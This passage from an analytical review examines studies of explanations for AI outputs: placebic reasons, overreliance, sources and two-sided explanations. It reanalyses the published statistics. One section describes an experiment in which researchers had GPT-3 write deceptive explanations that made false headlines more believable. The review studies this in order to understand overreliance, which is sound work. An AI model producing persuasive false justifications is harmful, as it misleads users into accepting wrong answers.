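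This brings the third position close to the second for many medical and technical decisions. If a reason can persuade a user but can't help her check the prediction, a designer who takes verifiability seriously should leave the reason out and state the prediction with its track record. The patient might still ask for the reason, since she can take it to a radiologist who can check it.

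## Do users respond to the reason or to its mere presence?

Choosing a reason carefully is worthwhile only if users take in its content. If they notice only that the system has given a reason, any sentence with "because" in it would do. The best-known evidence that people may respond this way comes from a psychology experiment about jumping the queue at a photocopier.

### "Because I have to make copies"

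In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached 120 people about to use a copier in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason (the experimenter was in a rush), and the rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. Langer and colleagues called this last reason "placebic". A placebic explanation, or empty reason, has the form of a reason but adds no information.

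When the favour was small, meaning that the person at the copier had more pages to copy than the experimenter, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none at all, and 42% agreed when they heard about the rush.

Langer and colleagues suggest that people follow a script for small favours, saying yes whenever the request comes with a reason. They suggest people consider the reason itself only when saying yes would inconvenience them.

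These percentages come from small groups. For the small favour, 14 of 15 people agreed after the empty reason and 9 of 15 after none. For the large favour, the advantage of the real reason was not statistically significant. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Gelman (2024) calculates that the 33-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. The standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation, and researchers usually want an effect about twice as large. The evidence that the gain depended on the size of the favour is weaker, because the gains for small and large favours differed by an estimated 33 points with a standard error of 19.

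Popular accounts of the experiment leave out the large favour. Gelman found the claim that "because" persuades people whatever follows it in both a news article and a business book. When the small and large favours are pooled, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one, so the real reason raised agreement twice as much as the empty one.

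*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) tested the copier request with other reasons. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed after "because I don't want to wait" than after "because I feel really sick", although both reasons have the same form. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, repeated requests from the original experiment but did not reproduce its results. Gelman searched for other replications and found none, though researchers have cited the original more than 1,500 times.

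Folkes's first result is good evidence against the claim that any reason will do. But people may still skim a reason and stop to think about it only when something seems wrong. The result is compatible with this milder claim because "I don't want to wait" is a bad reason, whereas "I have to make copies" is merely uninformative. In a reply to Folkes, Langer and colleagues maintained only that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

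Many decisions about an AI system's output, such as whether to accept a film recommendation, resemble the small favour in that little depends on them. But users can reject a recommendation without the awkwardness of refusing a stranger who is waiting.

### The unwanted salad

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals with a diet app for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilos. Salad was her least favorite food, and she preferred to eat something else if it didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

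Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. The placebic group read that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The group with real explanations read that it would do so "since the number of calories and nutritional values has been calculated" from their personal details, and also saw how certain the system was.

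Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten people given placebic explanations and four of the ten given real ones. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm's workings easier to understand, although the texts contained no information about how it worked.

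This looks like the small-favour result, but the two groups of four people gave different reasons for choosing the salad. Those with placebic explanations said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Those with real explanations cited the system's high certainty, so they had evidently read the explanations.

The placebic text also contained some relevant information. The mother was willing to eat salad if the alternatives were much worse for her diet, so a promise that the salad would give the best result was relevant even without a justification. The people who saw no explanations presumably didn't see that promise, and it may have done more to persuade the others to accept the salad than the "since" clause that followed it.

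Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them for significance, which seems right with groups of ten. If the placebic text had no effect and four of these twenty people would have chosen salad anyway, all four would end up in the same group about 9% of the time. Everyone in the study also had a background in IT, so they weren't typical end users. Salad was neither a right nor a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether the people who followed the advice should have.

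### When to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a task with correct answers and a larger sample of 189 online participants, 63 in each group. Participants read about invented people and couples and chose the age when each person should start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer years of them, so the best age depends partly on how long someone will live.

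Participants first practised on ten cases. After each case, everyone saw the best ages, and two groups also saw an explanation from an AI agent. One placebic explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which only repeats the answer. The informative explanation for the same case was that the person had a long lifespan and so should file later to get larger monthly payments. Participants then did ten more cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

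In this test, people who had seen informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen placebic explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The informative group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = .0025), but not significantly better than the group without explanations (p = .073). The informative group also earned a significantly larger bonus, which lost a quarter of its full value for each year of error, than both the placebic group (p = .0075) and the group without explanations (p = .036). The evidence that informative explanations are better than placebic ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better than none.

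Shymanski and colleagues also report that placebic explanations and no explanations led to equivalent performance. They counted two groups as equivalent if their average errors differed by less than half a year. This margin is generous because the average error of the group given informative explanations was only about a third of a year lower than that of the group given none.

The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048 for equivalence). Two of the three statements behind this score were about enjoying the agent or working with it, which people can do without learning anything from it.

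The ratings of the agent don't show that placebic explanations, which give an empty reason, satisfy people more than no explanation, because people without explanations had no agent to rate. All three groups rated how well the practice had prepared them, and on that measure placebic explanations brought no detectable gain over none (p = .607), although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted one. Ratings of the practice depended more on how well people did. Those who made larger errors in the test were less satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39), whichever explanations they had seen.

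The informative group learned how pensions work, which is different from learning when to doubt an AI system. The agent's answers were always correct, so participants had no errors to catch. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people did better on chess puzzles after informative explanations than after placebic ones, but that result is also about learning a subject.

### Users who weren't taken in

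Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, studied 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 using Wiski, a website that recommends mathematics exercises. The placebic explanation for an exercise was "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The real explanation included a statement that the exercise matched the pupil's level, an estimate of how many attempts the pupil would need, and a chart of how many attempts other pupils had made.

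Real explanations raised a combined trust score more than placebic explanations (p = .013) or no explanation (p = .014) did. Placebic explanations had no detectable effect on the score. The score includes how transparent the website seemed, which a real explanation should raise almost by definition. No kind of explanation detectably increased trust as measured by a single direct question.

Some pupils noticed that the placebic explanation gave no real reason and asked why the exercise suited them. Another wrote that the algorithm had recommended the exercise and "thus I trust the algorithm". Two pupils who had received no explanation seemed to believe they had received one.

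Pupils given placebic explanations accepted more of the recommended exercises than pupils given none (p = .039), but the test was one-sided and each group had about a dozen pupils. A two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly .08. If the difference is real, the empty reason changed what pupils did but not how much they said they trusted the website.

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, used a much larger sample of 300 Americans. Participants rated ten health claims from certainly false to certainly true, and rated each claim again after seeing a simulated AI system's verdict on it. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw a poor reason, which might be vague, support the opposite conclusion or discuss cats when the claim was about humans. A third group also saw a reason, but a plausible one written by ChatGPT.

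Averaged across the ten claims, 57.5% of people moved towards the verdict when it came without a reason, 59.6% when it came with a poor reason and 68.8% when it came with a plausible one. Most of the influence came from the verdict itself. Plausible content added to it, whether the verdict was right or wrong, but the mere presence of a reason added almost nothing. However, some of the poor reasons were vague and others contradicted the verdict, so a gain from the vague ones may have cancelled out a loss from the contradictory ones.

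A nonsensical explanation can also reduce trust in a system. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with an automatic classifier's labels. They analysed 286 responses from nine groups. The explanations highlighted about four words in each tweet. Some groups saw the words that had most influenced the classifier, while others saw words picked at random.

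Neither genuine nor random highlights raised reported trust, whether the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. For the 76% classifier, the average trust score was 2.6 with genuine highlights and with none, but random highlights lowered it significantly to 2.2. Random highlights are only loosely comparable to placebic explanations, because highlights aren't sentences and a random word can look wrong as well as uninformative.

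Behaviour again differed from reported trust. People who used the most accurate classifier reported the most trust when they saw no highlights, but they were most likely to switch from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one when they saw genuine highlights. They switched in 36% of possible cases with genuine highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. However, this classifier made so few mistakes that each person had about one chance to be misled, and the pattern didn't appear with the 76%-accurate classifier (12%, 13% and 11%).

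Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, studied what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but are unrelated to how the system decided. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. They could change their answers after seeing the guesses of a simulated AI system that was right half the time. For half of the participants, each AI guess came with a reason that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

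Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus reasons switched to the system's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no reasons. That difference is well within chance, and both groups switched 8% of the time on average, so it is at most a hint that the bogus reasons put people off. The group with bogus reasons had also done better before seeing them (70% correct against 63%), so they may have had less cause to change their minds.

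People who saw the bogus reasons nevertheless reported slightly more trust, although only 31 participants filled in that questionnaire. Some of the reasons mentioned things like the singer's delivery, even though the system supposedly had only the lyrics, artist and country to work from, and nobody remarked on this. Unlike "I have to make copies", these reasons had plenty of content. The experiment had no group that saw genuine reasons, so it can't show whether people would have treated those differently.

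Some of the conflict between these studies may come from whether people think a human or a machine is giving the reason. Shymanski and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Liu in which placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. In a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, placebic explanations made human comment moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. People may still take an empty reason from a person as a courtesy, in which case the photocopier result should carry over only weakly to machines. This isn't a firm rule, since Shymanski and colleagues also cite work by Pias and colleagues in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

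### Separating presence from content

Most studies of explanations compare a group that sees a reason with a group that sees none, as Buçinca and colleagues did with their plates of food. Any difference between two such groups could come from what the reason contains or from the fact that there is one. A third group that sees an empty reason lets researchers divide the difference in two:

*effect of presence = result with an empty reason − result with no reason*

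*effect of content = result with a real reason − result with an empty reason*

The table does this for the experiments with all three groups and the necessary published figures. Two of them used poor reasons or random highlights in place of empty reasons.

| Outcome | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason | Effect of presence | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour (Langer and colleagues) | 60% | 93% | 94% | +33 points | +1 point |
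| Agreed to a large favour (Langer and colleagues) | 24% | 24% | 42% | 0 | +18 points |
| Chose the salad (Eiband and colleagues) | 0% | 40% | 40% | +40 points | 0 |
| Moved towards the verdict (Sergeeva and colleagues) | 57.5% | 59.6% | 68.8% | +2.1 points | +9.2 points |
| Reported trust, 76% classifier (Papenmeier and colleagues) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Error in choosing a pension age (Shymanski and colleagues) | 2.87 years | 3.05 years | 2.52 years | +0.18 years | −0.53 years |

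Learning and later performance depend on the content of the reason. Users can't learn anything from an empty reason, and none of these experiments found that empty reasons improved performance.

The mere presence of a reason affects satisfaction and reported trust more easily, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the photocopier story. The pension study found that satisfaction with the agent hardly depended on content, but it didn't find that an empty reason raised satisfaction. Eiband and colleagues' results from thirty people suggest that the presence of a reason is enough to raise reported trust, while the results from pupils on the mathematics website and people labelling tweets suggest that it isn't. When an empty reason does raise trust, the explanation effect probably isn't the cause, because the reason gives people so little to imagine.

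Whether people follow advice seems to depend on the mere presence of a reason in some situations and on its content in others. Langer and colleagues would expect content to matter when the stakes are high. But stakes can't fully explain the difference, since the people who rated health claims had almost nothing to lose and still responded to the content of the reasons.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers include a placebic group, because without one they can't attribute an explanation's effect to its content. Studies also need a group that gets no reason. If Papenmeier and colleagues had compared only genuine and random highlights on the 76% classifier, they would have found trust 0.4 points higher with genuine highlights and might have concluded that explanations build trust. Comparison with the group without highlights shows that genuine highlights did not change trust and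 random ones lowered it.

Unlike patients given a placebo pill, readers can often tell when they have been given an empty reason. In the study of health claims, 42% of the people who saw poor reasons complained about the quality of the advice. On the mathematics website, the pupils who saw placebic explanations gave the lowest median ratings for the site's competence and integrity. If empty reasons irritate people, comparing real reasons with them will overstate the benefit of the real ones.

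A good placebic explanation must therefore match the real one in length, tone and every claim except the reason. For the robot among the boulders, "I will stand still because that is the best move for me now" could be the control for "I will stand still because no gap is wide enough for me".

Eiband and colleagues also suggest that real products could use placebic explanations as placeholders until a system knows enough about a new user to give a real reason. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because it may make a system seem less honest. An action-only explanation would serve the same purpose without appearing to give a reason.

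## Do reasons help users tell correct outputs from wrong ones?

Users may take in a reason and still accept more errors because of it. A reason helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it raises acceptance of right outputs more than acceptance of wrong ones, or lowers acceptance of right outputs less. In the best-known early study, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021 and summarised by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct.

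Researchers have since run similar tests with language models, which can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. Most of these studies find that reasons make people accept more answers. It is less clear whether the effect is equal for right and wrong answers, and some of the published figures are more favorable to reasons than the accompanying summaries.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

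The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' study judged answers they could hardly check themselves. One group saw only the answer, another saw an argument for it, and there were three other groups, with 25 people in each. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set.

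One of the other groups saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates while working towards an answer. Another saw a summary of the trace, much like those that commercial chatbots display. The last saw a two-sided explanation, which argues for and against the answer. The justifications could be up to 250 words long, and the two-sided explanations up to 250 words for each side.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgments |
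|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

The paper also gives a second, slightly different set of figures for accuracy and for recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. These allow a check on the column for wrong answers. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranging gives:

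*wrong answers accepted (%) = 100 − (2 × accuracy − recall)*

The group that saw only the answer had 53.8% accuracy and 60.9% recall, so it accepted about 53% of the wrong answers. The justification group had 58.3% accuracy and 75.0% recall, so it accepted about 58% of them. The two-sided group had 60.4% accuracy and 67.7% recall, so it accepted about 47%. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but the results are within 1.3 points of the shares printed there for all five groups.

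### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. In their view, only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their figures don't fit this summary well. Compared with the answer alone, justifications raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 6 points to 16. If justifications had only made people more willing to accept any answer, both rates would have risen by similar amounts. In the invented example with 100 outputs, by contrast, reasons raised accuracy while the gap halved.

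People who saw the reasoning trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw the answer alone, and far more right ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21.0 points, slightly larger than the two-sided group's. Both the two-sided group and the group that saw summaries accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, although Palod and colleagues claim that only the two-sided group did.

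People who saw two-sided explanations and people who saw only the answer each accepted 57.3% of all answers, compared with 66.0% for people who saw a justification. But those who saw both sides accepted 7.3 points more of the right answers than the answer-only group, and 7.3 points fewer of the wrong ones. Justifications seem to have increased reliance and also somewhat improved people's choice of which answers to accept.

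People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83.0% of cases, they said the justification had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, even though a different model had written the justification. They said this of the reasoning trace in only 56.5% of cases. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). A trace that seems unhelpful may make people less willing to accept the answer, which was often the right response for these problems.

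### What groups of 25 can show

With 25 people judging four right and four wrong answers each, every acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgments. The standard error is about 5 points for each rate and about 10 points for a change in the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. Justifications widened that gap by 9.8 points, and two-sided explanations widened it by 14.6. These standard errors are too small, because they treat one person's judgments as unrelated to each other. The study therefore can't establish whether justifications help or are uninformative. Reliably detecting a 10-point change in the gap would take nearly 200 people per group.

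The formal tests in the paper's appendix all compare another group with the group given two-sided explanations. None compares justifications with the answer alone, although the claim that justifications don't inform people depends on that comparison. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgments gave p-values below .05. Compared with the two-sided group, people who saw only the answer had 0.72 times the odds of judging correctly (p = .032), and people who saw a justification had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = .017).

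These two results are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Palod and colleagues ran twelve tests and describe no correction for doing so. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, but the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0, so the true difference could be zero. The margins of error for the two significant results are also a fifth to a quarter narrower than the raw counts would give, although allowing for differences between people and questions normally makes them wider. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger test.

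### Questions that most people get wrong

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment. Their 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions, most of them yes-or-no, after seeing a response from an imaginary AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity to control what each one contained.

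Half of the responses each participant saw were wrong. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of supporting explanation, three links to sources, or both. Kim and colleagues got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Like Palod and colleagues' justifications, these explanations are one-sided.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers overall |
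|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages each row's results for right and wrong answers. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer tended to sound more plausible. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the correct answer is no).

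In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. The researchers conclude that explanations increase both appropriate reliance and overreliance. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a larger rise for right answers than for wrong ones. Neither study shows that this difference is more than chance. The 4.6-point rise has a standard error of about 3 points, so the increase in overreliance is also uncertain.

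They do report that the effect of explanations on accuracy depended on whether Theta was right (p < .001). However, this is weak evidence about whether explanations help users tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Agreeing with Theta makes users correct when it is right and incorrect when it is wrong, so a general rise in agreement would produce this result almost automatically.

When Theta's answer was wrong, adding an explanation also reduced how often participants wrote a follow-up question, from 65.3% to 27.6% of the time, and raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Theta never replied to the follow-up questions, so the experiment may miss some of the harm that explanations do in real conversations, where asking again can reveal a mistake.

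Asking the AI again may not reveal much, though. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with the real ChatGPT, then tried again with a list of suggested prompts, such as "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong". They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

### Why sources did better

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources raised users' agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered their agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. Sources were the only addition whose effect clearly differed between right and wrong answers (p = .002). This result fits the argument for verifiable reasons, since a link gives users somewhere to check the answer.

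However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, and only 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw the links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. Clicking may have helped, but people who click may also be more careful in general.

Some participants treated links as a signal even when they didn't open them. One called missing links "a red flag", and 29 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. Judging answers by whether they have links would be a poor rule in real use, where a chatbot can attach links to a wrong answer too. The sources in Kim and colleagues' study were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues note that other researchers have found made-up and inaccurate sources in AI output. A user who trusts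 any answer with links would have no protection against such sources.

One case from the preliminary study shows how a source can help. A participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted the answer at first, then checked a source and found the mistake. The source helped because the answer depended on a single fact that was easy to look up.

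Adding an explanation to the sources undid some of their benefit. Agreement with wrong answers was 68.2% with sources alone, 76.9% with sources and an explanation, and 78.2% with only the answer. People also clicked on sources slightly less often with an explanation (25.0% against 28.2% for right answers), though this difference could be due to chance. Putting a persuasive paragraph above a list of links may give users less reason to open them.

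### Reasons that defend a wrong answer

Reasons probably do most harm when they are written to support something false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could change each rating after seeing an AI system's verdict. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation by the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had told to complete the sentence "This is true because..." or "This is false because...".

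A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = .009). Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and explanations lowered it further. As in Sergeeva and colleagues' study of health claims, most of the influence came from the verdict, and a plausible reason added to it.

The comparison in the paper's title is harder to interpret. People changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, and Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be why. A simpler possibility is that someone who already doubts a false headline can lower her rating only slightly when an honest explanation agrees with her, but can raise it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts her. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison. Judging whether explanations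 helped or harmed people overall would require knowing how much the honest ones added to honest verdicts, and Danry and colleagues concentrate on the deceptive ones.

At least one of their trivia items seems to have its labels reversed. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item, but it shows how easily a plausible reason can get past people who are checking it, including these researchers.

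In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) gave 162 people predictions from an unreliable system on a task that people could hardly judge for themselves. Participants who also saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system more than those who saw only its predictions, and they more often aligned their own predictions with its predictions.

But having something to compare it with isn't always enough. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how suitable six job applicants were. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI system's score, and half also saw an explanation of the score. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

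Hunsicker and colleagues found that participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than participants who didn't. For accurate scores, explanations made little difference. The researchers had expected explanations to make the inaccurate scores stand out, since a reader could compare the stated grounds with the CV.

This result is less favorable to reasons than those of Palod and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, who found the larger rise for right answers. Part of the difference may be that participants could reach roughly the accurate score by reading the CV themselves, so an explanation could bring them much closer only to an inaccurate score. Participants could also adjust a score partway, so the experiment could detect shifts that a yes-or-no choice would have missed.

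Even without deliberate deception, people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see the explanations it gives by default. Palod and colleagues cite this finding from a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues.

### Flaws that readers notice

Reasons can help users notice a wrong answer when the reasons contain a visible flaw. Three of Kim and colleagues' twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, a share of about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent (p = .002).

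This supports the idea that some people read reasons and use what they find. But about seven in ten still agreed with an answer whose explanation contradicted it, only slightly below the 73.2% who agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation. The contradictions also happened to appear in three questions rather than being assigned at random, and people may have been more sceptical about those questions anyway. A smaller study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people in each condition, had already found that explanations increase overreliance and that inconsistencies can reduce it.

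Danry and colleagues found something similar with reasons that don't support their conclusion. Deceptive explanations with logical gaps led to less belief in false headlines than logically valid ones did (p = .02), but the researchers detected no difference for true headlines. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that it had announced a bus tour with a different name, which wouldn't make the headline true even if it had happened.

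In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in an AI system's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a situation, and the system's judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with several steps of reasoning. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some cases and altered it in others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked the workers whether the reasoning contained an error.

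| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented details but not missing steps. This is a practical problem because Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six AI models and found that missing steps were the most common kind of error. Missing steps are probably hard to notice because the remaining steps can all be true and relevant.

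Park and colleagues' table shows that contradictions and invented details in the reasoning reduced both agreement and trust, though they stress that people keep agreeing with flawed reasoning. Agreement fell modestly, by about 0.7 and 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. A modest drop may be appropriate, since a verdict can be right even when the reasoning for it is bad. The study had no group that saw only the verdict, so it can't show whether people would have judged better without any reasoning. Asking about errors first may also have made participants more critical than usual.

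Confident phrases in the reasoning, such as "without doubt", also lowered the odds that people would report an error by roughly 40% compared with a neutral tone. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the effect.

Whether people act on a visible flaw may depend on how they think of language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study with 604 participants, people relied less on logically inconsistent responses after watching a short video that presented language models as machines. These viewers saw the same reasons as other participants but seem to have been more alert to problems with them.

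### Giving both sides

A two-sided explanation gives users a case against the answer every time, so they don't have to depend on the system contradicting itself by accident. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, in which an editor reads about a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding whether to publish it.

The case against an answer will only improve users' judgments if it is stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. That seems possible even when the model writing it can't identify the wrong answers, because it can find real mistakes in a wrong answer, while any problems it raises with a correct answer would be made up.

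Palod and colleagues give an example of the second kind. One problem asked for the value of an integral, and the system's answer was right. The argument for the answer worked through the calculation. The argument against it listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but didn't show that the system had made any of them. Readers who noticed this difference had a fair reason to accept the answer, but others might have doubted the calculation.

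The two-sided format may make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw both sides accepted fewer right answers than people who saw only a justification (67.7% against 74.0%). People who saw no reason accepted the fewest. Attempts to reduce overreliance often make people more cautious in general. Palod and colleagues cite research by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions made people rely less on a language model when it was wrong, but didn't improve appropriate reliance.

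The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long as the justifications, but length probably doesn't account for their results. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to prefer longer explanations, which should lead them to accept more wrong answers, and here they accepted fewer. A more serious gap in the evidence is that no group saw only the case against the answer, so we can't tell whether people need to weigh two arguments or whether a list of possible problems would work as well in half the space.

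### What users already know

Differences in prior knowledge could explain some of the conflict between these results. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer, might work it out with more time, or couldn't solve it. The percentages below show how often participants judged the AI system's answers correctly.

| Could the participant solve it? | Answer alone | Justification | Two-sided explanation |
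|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer at once | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might, with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| No | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best without any explanation, presumably because they compared the system's answer with their own. For them, an argument can only add doubt or a false sense of agreement. People who might have solved the problem seem to have gained most from reasons, perhaps because they could follow an argument they couldn't have produced. Those who had no idea gained less. The pattern is plausible, but some of the percentages in the top row may come from as few as 13 judgments.

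People's prior beliefs can also mislead them. Kim and colleagues' questions had surprising answers, so participants often already believed the wrong answers that Theta gave. An explanation for a wrong answer then confirmed what they thought, and they had little reason to examine it. Explanations might have seemed more helpful on questions with less surprising answers, and Kim and colleagues warn that their choice of difficult questions may limit how widely the results apply.

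In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their knowledge of a topic more highly were more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations (p = .02). They may have been overconfident. Alternatively, because they rated their knowledge after judging the headline, a well-written explanation may have made them feel better informed. Scores on a test of how well people resist a tempting wrong answer made no detectable difference.

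### How often the system is wrong

Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Danry and colleagues all used systems that were wrong about half the time. This is a sensible way to study errors, because people see plenty of them. But the error rate also affects which explanation looks best. As in the invented example, explanations that make people accept more outputs help more when the system is usually right.

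If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates found in Palod and colleagues' study, the share of correct judgments would change with the system's accuracy as follows.

| System is right | Answer alone | Justification | Two-sided explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 53% | 58% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 57% | 68% | 65% | 80% |
| 95% of the time | 60% | 72% | 67% | 95% |

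Justifications lead to more correct decisions than two-sided explanations once the system is right more than about 64% of the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, people given two-sided explanations instead of justifications would accept about one fewer wrong answer in every 200, but would reject about twelve more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about eleven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for a drug dose but clearly isn't for a film recommendation.

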